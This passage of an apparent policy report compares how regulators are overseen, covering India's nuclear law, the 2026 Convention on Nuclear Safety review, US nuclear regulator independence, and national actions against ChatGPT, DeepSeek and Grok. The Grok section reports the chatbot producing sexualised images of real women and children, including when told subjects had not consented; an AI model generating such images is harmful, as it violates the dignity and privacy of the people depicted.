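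Much will depend on the detailed rules. The Department of Atomic Energy wrote the draft and published it on 14 August 2026, with three weeks for comments. World Nuclear News' *India begins public consultation on SHANTI Bill rules* reports that India would license a foreign reactor design only if the regulator in its country of origin had already approved it and a plant of that design was operating somewhere. India would therefore rely partly on another country's regulator and have a practical interest in how good that regulator was.

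The rules were still in draft in early September, when the state-owned power company NTPC asked for changes, including faster licensing, according to Business Standard's *NTPC suggests four amendments to draft SHANTI rules for nuclear power* (2026). The request, though not improper, is an early example of the commercial pressure the board will face as more firms apply.

### How much credit the reviewers deserve

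The problem had been identified before the reviewers' first mission, in the 2011 bill and the 2012 audit, and a government department had already drafted a remedy. The recommendation did not produce a quick result, since the government withdrew its proposed bill the year after the mission.

The wish for private and foreign investment probably explains the act's timing better. Earlier proposals that dealt mainly with the regulator failed, and the one that passed was part of a much larger law that lets private Indian companies and joint ventures build and own nuclear plants. India's target is 100 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2047, and the government's Press Information Bureau, in an explainer on the bill, presented a single new law as a way to give nuclear power a larger role. The law also removed operators' right to recover compensation from suppliers of defective equipment, which favours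 foreign reactor manufacturers. By August 2026 the American nuclear industry was preparing detailed comments on the draft rules, according to The New Indian Express' *US nuclear industry set to make detailed submissions to India* (2026).

Private investment also gives the government a new reason to want a credible regulator. A private company competing with the Nuclear Power Corporation would have good grounds to worry if its rival's parent department could influence safety decisions. The act only partly addresses that worry, which suggests that investors did not insist on full separation or that the government would not grant it. Investors have had little chance to test the system so far. In July 2026 the government told parliament that it had issued no private licences, according to webindia123's *Govt informs Parliament no private nuclear licences granted* (2026).

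The missions still deserve some credit. India formally asked for the follow-up in September 2019 and set up its committee on the board's legal status the next year. Officials may have wanted to show the returning reviewers some progress, although the dates alone don't prove it. The 2022 report then recorded that India had not met the recommendation, while the board was describing the visit much more favourably. Without the missions, India would probably still have passed a law to attract investors, but it might have felt less need to include the regulator.

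Peer reviewers can document a gap in a regulator's independence but cannot fix it. After 2015 the board could reorganise its own inspections, but only ministers and parliament could change its legal status. The new act does not by itself close the recommendation. If India invites another mission, the reviewers will have to decide whether a board appointed by the Department of Atomic Energy is separate enough from the industry the department oversees.

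## The Convention on Nuclear Safety and its 2026 review meeting

Japan and India chose to invite their foreign reviewers, but the Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since October 1996, requires every member to report to the others on the safety of its nuclear power plants, normally every three years. Each member must also answer the others' questions, which can cover its regulator as well as its plants. The members do this in writing and at a meeting in Vienna, and nobody visits the country to check what its government says.

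### What the treaty requires

The convention applies to civil nuclear power plants on land. Article 8 requires each state to set up a regulatory body and give it adequate authority, competence, money and staff. The state must also take appropriate steps to ensure "an effective separation" between the regulator's functions and those of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy.

The article does not define "effective separation". It has no rules on who appoints or dismisses regulators, who sets their budget, or whether a president or prime minister may give them instructions. Governments with very different arrangements can therefore all claim to comply. Other duties are just as broad. Article 6 calls for all reasonably practicable improvements at older plants. If a plant cannot be made safe enough, its government should plan to close it as soon as practically possible, but may consider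 the country's energy needs and the social and economic effects.

Each review takes most of a year. According to the Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026), governments had to submit their national reports for the latest meeting by 1 September 2025. Other members had until 15 December to send written questions and comments, and answers were due by 16 March 2026. In its report, each government goes through the treaty article by article and explains how it has responded to the findings of earlier meetings and international peer review missions, so the other members expect a country that has hosted an IRRS mission to report what it did about the advice.

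For the 2026 review meeting, France's nuclear regulator, ASNR, sent questions and comments to more than 80 countries, and its staff and the French plant operators had to answer more than 240 in return, according to ASNR's *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

The members then meet for two weeks. In the first week they split into country groups, each of which mixes countries with large, small and no nuclear programmes. In 2026 there were seven groups, and the one chaired by a French commissioner had 14 countries to review in five days. Each government presents its report and takes questions, and the group then agrees on a review of that country by consensus. The country under review belongs to the group, so the group is unlikely to adopt a finding that the country firmly rejects.

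A group can praise a country for a "good practice", a proven idea that few others have adopted, or for an "area of good performance", something done well. It can also record suggestions and challenges, though a challenge is not always a criticism. In 2023, for example, one group told the United States that its challenges included continuing to prepare to license new reactors, according to *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wrote for the 2026 meeting.

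The treaty gives nobody the right to inspect a plant or a regulator, and it contains no penalties. Under Article 29, members who disagree about what the treaty means must consult one another at a meeting. Article 27 makes the debates on national reports confidential. Journalists can attend the opening session and part of the final one.

### The attempt to tighten it after Fukushima

In 2013 Switzerland proposed a binding change to Article 18, on design and construction. It would have required countries to make sure new plants could prevent accidents and, if one happened, avoid long-term contamination outside the site. Countries would also have had to use this goal as a guide when upgrading older plants, and those upgrades could have been expensive.

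At a diplomatic conference in February 2015, the members decided not to amend the treaty. They instead unanimously adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which set out similar aims as principles. According to the NRC, the declaration "does not establish new requirements".

The American report shows how easily a government can say that it meets the principles. The NRC writes that the United States has addressed them since the convention began, nearly two decades before they were drafted. It also says that its rules keep the risk of contamination outside a plant acceptably low, but as an indirect benefit rather than a direct goal. Switzerland had wanted to make this a goal. The declaration also calls for regular safety assessments of existing plants. Most countries carry out a full review of each plant at set intervals, but the NRC relies on continuous inspections and other programmes,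 which it says achieve the same thing. The IRRS team that visited in 2010 agreed that these programmes met the purpose of such reviews, so the NRC may well be right. But because the declaration is not binding, a country that disagrees can only ask questions.

### The meeting of April 2026

The tenth review meeting of the Convention on Nuclear Safety took place from 13 to 24 April 2026. The figures below come from its summary report, which the members also had to agree on by consensus.

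| | 2026 meeting |
|---|---|
| Members | 98 (97 states and Euratom, the EU's atomic energy community) |
| Members with plants in operation, under construction or shut down | 37 |
| Attended | 87, of which 8 did not present a report |
| Filed no national report | 13 |
| Filed a report late | 11 |
| Asked no written questions | 33 |
| Written questions | 5,481, with 5,246 answered on time, 156 late and 79 not at all |
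| Praise | 22 good practices and 207 areas of good performance |
| Criticism and tasks ahead | 164 challenges and 57 suggestions |

The 13 missing reports matter less for safety than they might seem to, because none of those countries has a nuclear power plant. Some lapses by countries with nuclear programmes are more worrying. China, which has one of the world's largest reactor fleets, filed its report late. Bangladesh, which is building its first plant, was one of three countries that did not answer the written questions they received. Iran has a power plant at Bushehr but is not a party to the convention.

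The 33 countries that asked no questions also missed a chance to learn about other countries' reactors. Under the convention, even a country without reactors can send a neighbour's government written questions about its plants and expect a reply. Of the 33, only Mexico has a working nuclear power plant, so the others had little to explain about their own reactors. Many of them probably don't have enough specialists to read dozens of long technical reports.

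The members acknowledged that a relatively high number of countries had only partially met their obligations, and that this made the reviews less effective. The presidents of the two previous meetings had raised similar concerns. In response, the members encouraged every country to take part fully and asked the convention's secretariat to continue its training, but they set no consequence for a country that stays away again.

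Members also acknowledged in 2026 that the groups differed in how they graded countries and in the results they reached, even though an earlier meeting had introduced checklists to make their praise more consistent. The number of good practices credited to a country therefore depends on its group as well as on its safety. The groups recorded slightly more praise than challenges and suggestions. The 79 members that presented reports received an average of about two challenges and fewer than one suggestion each.

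The summary report mentions the independence of regulators only once, in a passage on staffing that describes stable funding as essential to it. The chair, Faizan Mansoor of Pakistan, had asked for a "highly technical, constructive and non-political environment", and Grossi, the head of the IAEA, wanted geopolitical disputes dealt with elsewhere. Keeping politics out helps rival countries discuss reactor safety, but it makes it harder to ask whether a government is pressuring its regulator, since that is partly a political question.

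### The American regulator since 2025

The United States is a hard test for the convention. It has 94 working reactors, more than any other country. The NRC provides experts for more than ten IAEA peer review missions in an average year and trains foreign regulators, many of whom have good reason to stay on friendly terms with it. The NRC's legal position also changed a great deal between the 2023 and 2026 review meetings.

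Congress created the NRC in the 1970s to replace an agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The president appoints its five commissioners to five-year terms with the Senate's consent, and no more than three can belong to the same party. By law, a president can remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

In February 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14215, which covers independent agencies generally. It ended the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's exemption from sending its planned regulations to the White House budget office for review. It also told the heads of independent agencies to coordinate their policies and priorities with the president's office.

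Executive Order 14300 followed in May and dealt only with the NRC. It required the commission to carry out sweeping reforms by the end of 2026 and made it official policy to quadruple the country's fleet of commercial reactors by 2050 (Martucci, 2026, *A ‘wholesale revision’ of US nuclear rules is on the table*). In June Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner who had chaired the NRC under President Biden. Hanson said Trump had removed him without cause and contrary to existing law.

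The courts have since changed the law in Trump's favor. In emergency rulings, the Supreme Court let him dismiss members of three other independent agencies, including the consumer product safety agency (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). On 29 June 2026 it ruled on the principle in a case about the Federal Trade Commission, overturning a 91-year-old precedent by six votes to three and holding that Trump had lawfully fired a commissioner without cause. The clause that was supposed to protect her, quoted in NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), has the same wording as the one for nuclear commissioners.

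That case did not concern the NRC, but the NRC's commissioners have probably lost their protection too. The dissenting justices named the NRC among the agencies whose heads a president could now remove without cause, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Critics fear that Trump could use the ruling against the NRC, according to *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026). The justices treated the Federal Reserve as an exception.

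Meanwhile, the NRC has proposed several dozen rule changes since May 2025, by Martucci's count. One of the latest, at 339 pages, would reduce reporting of non-emergency events, allow more flexible control room staffing and change earthquake risk requirements. The NRC says this would not compromise public safety. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* calls the proposal the latest step in carrying out an order to refocus the agency on encouraging new nuclear power.

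Another proposal bears more directly on Article 8. In April 2026 the NRC published a plan for reviewing reactor designs that the Department of Energy or the Department of War had already authorised. The Department of Energy also promotes nuclear power, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, an American non-profit that works on advanced reactors, points out that the convention reflects the need to keep the NRC separate from that promotion. The alliance supports using earlier federal work to speed up licensing, but it said in its comment on the plan that the new procedure also had to preserve the NRC's independence (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2026).

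The commission's chair, Ho Nieh, rejects the idea that it has lost its autonomy. "Independence does not mean isolation," he argued in June 2026, adding that the soaring demand for power requires regulators to license reactors faster (Acharya, 2026). Even before Trump returned to office, Congress wanted faster licensing, and a bipartisan 2024 law made the NRC add the "deployment" of nuclear technology to its mission statement. Faster decisions are not necessarily less safe, and the commission still has its own inspectors and a budget of more than $900 million. None of the changes proves that the White House has altered a particular safety decision.

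### What the United States told the other members

The NRC finished the American report in August 2025, after both orders and Hanson's dismissal. It described the February order fairly, including the loss of the exemption from White House review, and said that it was still evaluating the order. But the NRC also says twice in the report that commissioners may be removed only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, without mentioning that the president had removed Hanson two months earlier. Neither passage mentions the May order, although the NRC's list of changes shows that its staff had revised both since the previous report.

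The sentence about removal described the statute accurately, but a foreign official who relied on it would have misjudged how secure a commissioner's job was. The meeting took place in April 2026, two months before the Supreme Court's ruling, and the next one is in April 2029. The other members may wait three years before they formally review the commission's new legal position.

No public record shows whether anyone challenged the Americans about this in 2026. The summary report does not discuss any country's regulator by name, and the debates were confidential. The written questions may come out later. NRC's web page *The United States of America National Report* lists each edition, along with a supplement to the 2022 report. The commission published that supplement in February 2024, 11 months after the review meeting for the 2022 report. By July 2026 the page listed no supplement to the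 new report. Foreign regulators may also have raised the subject in private. The head of the French regulator, for instance, met his American counterpart during the 2026 review meeting.

A review group can also discuss a question about independence without including it in its findings. When France presented its report, the discussion covered the recent reform of its nuclear oversight, but ASNR says the two main issues the group identified for France were its heavy load of licence applications and its position on running old reactors beyond 60 years.

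The United States probably satisfies the wording of Article 8, because the NRC is still a separate agency from the Department of Energy and the treaty does not require a regulator to be independent of the head of government. But the White House now promotes nuclear power and has set a target for the number of reactors. It also reviews the NRC's rules, expects its chair to coordinate policy and can probably dismiss its commissioners at will. It is hard to call this an effective separation of regulation from promotion, and the other countries in the convention would have been justified in asking about it.

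The members did confront one another in public over the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, which Russian forces have occupied since March 2022. Russia claimed in its national report that the plant had passed to its jurisdiction. Euratom, 26 EU members and 11 other countries condemned the claim in *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The UK government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) argued that only Ukraine could report on the plant and that the occupation was preventing Ukrainian organisations from meeting their duties under Articles 8 and 9, which cover the regulator and the plant operator. The summary report does not name the plant. It says only that one member could not fully meet its obligations because it had lost control of an installation in an armed conflict, and a footnote adds that some members disagreed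 about who should report on it. *Lithuania’s success in implementing the provisions of the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, a notice from the Lithuanian regulator (VATESI), does name the plant. Ukraine's regulator has the legal authority and has been through foreign reviews, but neither helps it inspect a plant that another country's army controls.

### Compulsory reviews in the European Union

The country group that examined the United States in 2023 noted that the country's last IRRS mission, in 2010, had covered only operating reactors. The group said the United States should decide when to host another mission and what to include in it. More than two years later, the NRC replied that it was "currently evaluating" the matter.

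The EU's nuclear safety directive requires member states to complete a peer review every ten years, according to the news agency NucNet. Under this rule, the United States would have needed a new mission by 2020. Each member state must assess its own regulatory system and then invite foreign experts to review relevant parts of it. IAEA officials told NucNet that IRRS missions had become the preferred way of doing this. The directive dates from 2009, and EU governments strengthened it in 2014 in response to Fukushima.

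The directive is also more specific than Article 8. A regulator may not seek or take instructions about its regulatory work from any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. It must have its own budget and procedures for handling conflicts of interest. If a government ignores these duties, the European Commission can take it to the EU's Court of Justice, which can eventually impose fines.

Compulsory reviews have their own weaknesses. A government could weaken its regulator the year after a mission and would not have to invite another mission for nine years. Requiring reviews by law also does not make the reviewers' judgement any better than it was in Japan in 2007.

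The EU's best-known joint review examined nuclear plants rather than regulators. In March 2011, two weeks after the Fukushima accident began, EU leaders called for "stress tests" of every nuclear power plant in the union. No law required this, but all 15 EU countries with plants took part, as did Switzerland and Ukraine. The tests assessed how each plant would cope with an earthquake, flood or extreme weather worse than its designers had planned for, what would happen if it lost all power or cooling, and whether staff could manage a severe accident.

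The plant operators did the first assessments, using a common set of questions. National regulators checked the results and wrote a report for each country. In early 2012, teams of experts from other countries and the European Commission read the reports, questioned the regulators and visited all 17 countries and some of their plants.

The Commission reported in October 2012 that almost every plant needed safety improvements, at a total cost of between €10 billion and €25 billion. At four reactors, operators would have had less than an hour to restore essential safety functions after losing all power or cooling. Each regulator then drew up an action plan, and experts from the other countries reviewed the plans in 2013 and again in 2015. The 2014 changes to the directive made a narrower version of the exercise permanent. EU countries now choose one technical subject every six years and review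 one another's work on it. They started with plant ageing in 2017, followed by fire protection in 2023.

The stress tests produced clearer results than the convention's country groups because everyone answered the same questions, the reports were public, and reviewers could visit the plants. But much of the evidence came from the operators' own calculations, and each national regulator decided which improvements to order. The tests also did not assess whether those regulators were independent enough to insist on expensive improvements.

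### Is the convention toothless?

Critics of the convention can cite much evidence from 2026. Thirteen members filed no report and faced no penalty. The United States described how the law protects commissioners without mentioning that one had been dismissed. Much of the process is also hidden from the public, who might otherwise add to the pressure. At the time of the meeting, only 12 members had published their reports on the IAEA's website. The rest were due to appear 90 days later, but any government could keep its report off the site.

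The convention's defenders say it was never meant to work through punishment. Grossi told the 2026 meeting that the convention was a platform for transparency and continuous improvement, and that its peer reviews were indispensable, especially for countries starting or considering nuclear power. Members answered almost 99% of the written questions, although nobody could have punished them for refusing. To answer, officials have to find out what their own country does and defend it to specialists who run similar systems.

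The convention would also probably have fewer members if it imposed penalties. Seven countries have joined since the previous meeting, including Egypt, which is building its first nuclear plant, and some of them would probably not have accepted foreign inspectors or fines. But new members do not always take part. Liberia, another of the seven, neither filed a report nor attended the 2026 meeting.

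The defenders' best argument is that the reviews leave a record. A country has to return three years later and say what it did about each challenge. The American report lists all the challenges from 2023 and where it deals with each one. Having to report back makes findings awkward to ignore and gives regulators something to show ministers when asking for more staff or money. On a new IRRS mission, however, the process has so far produced only a promise to consider one.

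As in India, outside pressure is much less effective when the government itself is the problem. Under the convention, the regulator usually writes the national report, and the more it depends on its government, the less likely it is to disclose that dependence to other countries. To describe the threat to its independence fully, the NRC would have had to criticise a president who had just dismissed one of its members. Governments could adopt a similar convention for the offices that oversee AI without agreeing to any inspections, but those offices would probably also be reluctant to report their dependence on their governments.

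The convention lets other countries raise issues that a regulator leaves out. They can ask about a dismissal reported in newspapers without needing the regulator's permission, and they normally get a written answer to a written question. Before the 2029 meeting, any of the other 97 members could ask the United States how it keeps its nuclear regulator separate from a White House that wants four times as many reactors.

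## National regulators and foreign chatbots: ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has stronger legal protection against government interference than many nuclear regulators. Parliament elects its four members for seven years, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids them to seek or take instructions from anyone. The European Commission can take a government to court for breaking such rules, as it can with the rules that protect nuclear regulators. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Hungary for ending its data protection commissioner's term early. Since 2023 the Garante has acted against several foreign chatbots, and its cases against ChatGPT and DeepSeek show the limits of its power over the companies behind them.

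### The order against ChatGPT

OpenAI, an American company that had no office in the EU at the time, launched ChatGPT in November 2022. On 20 March 2023 a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data. It suspected several breaches of the GDPR, including a failure to tell people what OpenAI did with their data, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The Italian supervisory authority temporarily suspended ChatGPT* (2023).

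A chatbot cannot answer people without processing what they type, so OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the company immediately told the Garante it was willing to cooperate. Its executives met the authority's board on 5 April, and within two days the company asked the Garante to lift the order. In *ChatGPT* (2023), a notice of 12 April, the Garante gave OpenAI until the end of the month to meet conditions on transparency, people's rights over their data and the legal basis for using that data in training.

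ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, after being unavailable there for about four weeks. OpenAI had published an explanation of the personal data it used in training and given people in Europe, including those who had never used ChatGPT, a form to object to that use. Italian users had to confirm that they were adults, or that they were at least 13 and had a parent's consent. People could ask OpenAI to delete false statements about them, but the company said it was technically unable to correct those statements. These useful changes applied to the notices, forms and access rules around the model, and the Garante did not make OpenAI retrain or withdraw the model itself.

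### The fine and the move to Ireland

The Garante investigated for another year and a half, and in December 2024 it announced a fine of €15 million. It had found that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and did not properly inform users, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. The Garante also faulted OpenAI for not notifying it of the March 2023 data breach and ordered the company to run a public awareness campaign.

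By then OpenAI had a European base in Ireland, where its subsidiary took over responsibility for European users' data in February 2024. Under the GDPR, any national authority can act against a company that has no establishment in the EU, but once a company has its main establishment in a member state, that state's authority leads cross-border cases. This spares the company from facing up to 27 national investigations. Ireland's Data Protection Commission therefore became the lead authority for OpenAI, and the Garante sent it the parts of the case that were still continuing. The Garante kept the events of 2023 because they had happened before OpenAI came to Ireland.

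The Court of Rome did not accept this division. It suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. The court decided the case on jurisdiction and did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026). The outcome fits a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together. The board said a case can pass to a new lead authority at any time before a final decision.

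A company under investigation in one member state can therefore change its regulator by opening an office in another. PPC Land's *How Europe’s AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) treats this as a structural weakness in European privacy enforcement. OpenAI's move to Ireland had this effect, although there is no sign that the company went there to escape the Garante. Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland.

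The temporary order of 2023 took ten days to issue and changed how OpenAI treated its users, while the fine took more than 20 months and achieved nothing. This suggests that a regulator gets more from a foreign company by threatening its access to users than by punishing it later, at least if the company wants those users.

Under the rule on lead authorities, foreign regulators can overrule a national authority that is too lenient, which an IRRS team cannot do. Ireland's regulator must send its draft decisions in cross-border cases to the other authorities concerned, and if they object and the regulators cannot agree, the board decides. In 2021 the board made the Irish regulator reconsider a proposed fine of up to €50 million for the messaging service WhatsApp, and the final fine was €225 million. However, the foreign regulators review only individual cases and don't examine whether the national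 authority is competent or free of improper influence.

### Three ways to use DeepSeek

On 28 January 2025, days after DeepSeek's chatbot became popular worldwide, the Garante wrote to the two Chinese companies that provide it. It asked what personal data the companies collected through the website and the app, for what purpose, and where they stored it, according to datenschutz notizen's *Italian Data Protection Authority bans DeepSeek for Italian market*.

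The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante (2025) called this answer entirely unsatisfactory. On 30 January it ordered them to immediately stop processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation. D'Ottavio points out in *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation* that this order was "definitive", unlike the first ChatGPT order. The Garante also asked the government to block the app, according to Silicon UK's *Italy Blocks DeepSeek Over Data Concerns*.

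The Garante had a good legal case. The GDPR covers companies abroad that offer services to people in the EU, and DeepSeek had no European establishment that would have given another country's authority the lead. But the lack of an establishment also left the Garante with no local office to search and probably nothing to seize if the companies ignored its order.

At the end of January 2025, Italians could use DeepSeek's R1 model in three ways, and the regulator's order affected each very differently.

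The order covered DeepSeek's own app and website because both send what people type to the two companies that the Garante named. The app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the day before. The website was harder to block because someone in Italy could reach it through a virtual private network, which makes a user appear to be in another country.

Because R1's weights were public, any cloud company could offer the model. Microsoft added it to its Azure service on 29 January. Azure customers sent their data to Microsoft, not DeepSeek, and the Garante's order named only the two Chinese companies, so as worded it did not apply to Microsoft. The Garante could have opened a case against such a host, and hosts are often easier to pursue because many have offices in Europe. But it would have had to find a fault in how that host handled data.

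People who download a compressed version of R1 and run it at home send nothing to DeepSeek, so the Garante's order did not cover them. A new order against home users would probably fail because the GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activity. An Italian business that runs R1 on customers' data does have duties under the GDPR, and the European Data Protection Board said in December 2024 that organisations using a model should check whether its developer trained it lawfully. The Garante could pursue such businesses one at a time, but it would first have to identify them.

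These gaps matter less for privacy than they may seem to. The Garante wanted to protect Italians' data from two companies that would not explain what they did with it, and neither a cloud copy nor a home copy sends those companies anything. The same order would have been nearly useless against dangerous abilities in the model, such as helping people make weapons. Italy could have dealt with the app more easily than with either kind of copy, and anyone planning harm would have had good reason to choose a private copy.

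### Grok's sexualised images

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. SpaceX has owned both xAI and the social network X since February 2026. On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's. In the days that followed, users used Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million such images between 29 December and 8 January, more than 23,000 of them showing children.

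Canada's privacy commissioner investigated both companies and quoted this estimate without endorsing it. The commissioner's full report, *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), also distinguishes three versions of Grok. X runs a chatbot inside its social network. xAI runs a standalone app and website, as well as an account called @Grok that answers users in public threads. Anyone could see what @Grok made in a public thread, but images from the other two versions stayed private unless the user shared them.

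Many governments responded within weeks. The table lists the main cases, with dates in 2026.

| Authority | Law | First formal step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's IT ministry | Information Technology Act | 2 January: told X to remove the content and report within 72 hours | On a list of authorities still investigating in mid-February |
| Indonesia's communications ministry | Rules for online services | 10 January: blocked Grok | Restored access on conditions on 1 February |
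| Malaysia's communications commission | Communications and Multimedia Act | 11 January: blocked Grok | Restored access on 23 January, after X added safeguards |
| Ofcom, the UK's media regulator | Online Safety Act | 12 January: opened an investigation of X | Still open, with no provisional finding by mid-October |
| California's attorney general | State law | 14 January: opened an investigation | Told xAI two days later to stop; investigation under way in February |
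| Canada's privacy commissioner | Federal privacy law | 15 January: opened two complaints | Found breaches on 11 June; companies promised reports and audits |
| European Commission | Digital Services Act | 26 January: opened proceedings against X | Undecided in early December |
| The UK's data protection authority | UK data protection law | 3 February: opened investigations of X and xAI | No outcome announced |
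| Ireland's Data Protection Commission | GDPR | 16 February: told X of an inquiry | No outcome announced |
| Attorneys general of Oregon and Virginia | State consumer protection law | 23 November: sued | Undecided |

French prosecutors had been investigating X since January 2025 and later widened their case to include Grok's deepfakes. Australian authorities were also investigating by mid-February 2026, according to Security Affairs' *Irish regulator probes X after Grok allegedly generated sexual images of children*.

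### Speed and fair procedure

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within three weeks of the new button's appearance, without first having to prove that a company had broken the law. The bodies that acted are not especially independent, since one is a ministry and the other is a commission that a minister can direct. Officials who can block a service over a weekend can stop real harm, but they could just as easily block one because it embarrassed the government.

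Ofcom's procedure is much slower. Ofcom must gather evidence, publish a provisional decision if it finds a likely breach, and let the company respond before making a final decision. Ofcom (2026) argued in February that such investigations typically take months and that a fair process makes decisions "stick". What happened to Italy's fine gives some support to that argument. But nine months into the case, Ofcom was still gathering evidence, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It could eventually fine X up to 10% of the company's worldwide revenue.

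X restricted Grok's image tool before any regulator had finished its investigation. Daily Sabah's *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images* reports that X limited the tool to paying subscribers around 9 January, which Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, called "not a solution". On 14 January X announced that @Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing. It also said it would block users from creating such images in places where they were illegal. A person's protection from some versions of Grok therefore depended partly on the law where the user was.

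The non-profit AI Forensics sampled Grok's images and found that over half of those from 25 December to 1 January showed people in minimal clothing. On 13 and 14 January, the share was close to 10%. Most of this drop came after the first blocks, the paywall and two weeks of bad publicity, and nobody can say how much each contributed. The figures count clothing, which is only a rough measure of illegal or non-consensual images.

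IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) describes a June investigation that found explicit images still on the platform. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites Reuters reporting that Grok still produced sexualised pictures of people even when users told it the subjects had not consented.

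### Gaps in the law at home

Some of the regulators' difficulties had nothing to do with borders. The UK's Online Safety Act covers search engines, publishers of pornography and services on which users share content. It does not generally apply when someone makes an image alone with a chatbot that does not search the internet, unless other users of the chatbot can see the image or the image is pornographic. For pornographic images, the duty is to keep children from seeing them. Ofcom could therefore investigate X, but not the creation of illegal images by xAI's standalone Grok.

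The UK's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), opened cases against both companies, because the law it enforces applies to any organisation that processes personal data. The ICO therefore had power over a foreign company that another British regulator could not act against for making the same images.

Canada's privacy commissioner had jurisdiction over X and xAI but no power to issue orders. The commissioner reasoned that a foreign company needs no physical presence in Canada if it has a "real and substantial connection" to the country. X and xAI had paying users there, and xAI reported about 1.3 million daily users. The companies argued that users were responsible for the images they requested. The commissioner answered that X and xAI had built the tool, hosted it and offered it as a business, so they needed the consent of the people in the pictures.

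Canada's privacy commissioner recommended that the companies suspend the tool until it had proper safeguards, according to Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*. The companies rejected his conclusions but promised quarterly reports and independent audits until the problem is fully resolved. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada welcomed these promises when it announced the findings in *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026), and asked for a law that would let the commissioner order changes and impose penalties.

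The promises will be hard to check. X told the commissioner that it had removed 126 posts by 6 March, after reports from Canadian users. xAI could not give a comparable figure for the standalone app because it had no reliable way to count such images.

In the EU, X had to assess the risks of its services before anything went wrong. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that in one of them X rated the spread of child sexual abuse images as a low risk. She thinks the Commission should rule that platforms may not leave built-in services out of these reports as they please. She also warns that the US government is pressing Europe to enforce the act less strictly. This pressure could affect the Commission more than the Garante, because the Commission also negotiates trade with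 Washington.

American states had the least excuse for delay, since the companies are American and the usual difficulty of reaching a foreign company hardly arises. Oregon and Virginia still took almost 11 months to sue. Both states accuse the companies of misleading consumers about Grok's safeguards, and Oregon also argues that offering the tool without adequate safeguards was itself unlawful (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*).

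### Did the regulators work together?

Jahangir (2026), in *Regulators Are Going After Grok and X*, complained in January that the authorities were acting separately. Some cooperation has followed. The ICO (2026), Britain's data protection authority, said it was working closely with Ofcom and with regulators abroad. The Data Protection Commission (2026) leads on data protection for the whole EU, so other European authorities don't have to repeat the work.

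It is much less clear that regulators have shared evidence. Canada's commissioner lists his sources as the companies' written answers and publicly available material, and mentions no files from other authorities. He has reached a finding, but Ofcom and the Commission have not, so the three have no joint finding. They might struggle to write one because they are investigating different questions. Canada asked whether people had consented to the use of their pictures, the Commission is asking whether X assessed its risks, and Ofcom is asking whether X protected users from illegal content. But all three need to know how Grok's safeguards worked and when the companies changed them, and one shared technical report could have told them.

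### How far market access goes

Optimists about national action say that companies will change their products to keep their users, wherever the companies are based. OpenAI did so for Italy within weeks. Malaysia got new safeguards in under two weeks. Even an informal warning can be enough. After Ofcom told X that some accounts could see pornography without an age check, X fixed the fault, and Ofcom dropped that part of the case without a finding.

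Sceptics reply that this works only on hosted services and visible harms, and they are right about hosting. If xAI had published the weights of its image model, no change it made in January would have affected the copies. A regulator may have little leverage even over hosted services. Griffiths (2026), Ofcom's head of online safety, says in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a parliamentary committee, that collecting fines from foreign sites without British assets is particularly challenging. Ofcom cannot ask a court to block a site merely for failing to pay a fine. Griffiths was asking for more powers, so he had reason to stress the gaps, but the letter describes real limits in the act.

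The sceptics are only partly right about visible harms. All three affairs began with something the public could see: leaked chat titles, a suddenly popular Chinese app, and pictures in public threads. But once the Garante had opened a case, it also asked about OpenAI's training data, which no user could have inspected. Ofcom found the fault in X's age checks after using its powers to demand information. These powers help a regulator examine parts of a service that users cannot see, once it has a reason to ask. They are less useful for discovering that a new model can, for example, help someone break into a power company's computers. That takes technical testing, preferably before release. Data protection authorities were not set up to do such testing, although the EU AI Act gives the Commission some powers to do it.

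The threat of losing market access has not been tested very hard either. OpenAI kept its model and X kept its image tool, so neither had to choose between a country's users and a product it cared about. DeepSeek faced only questions about data, and it replied that Italian regulators had no authority over it. It also had less to lose than OpenAI, because Italians could keep using its model through other companies or on their own computers.

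## The EU AI Office and models built outside Europe

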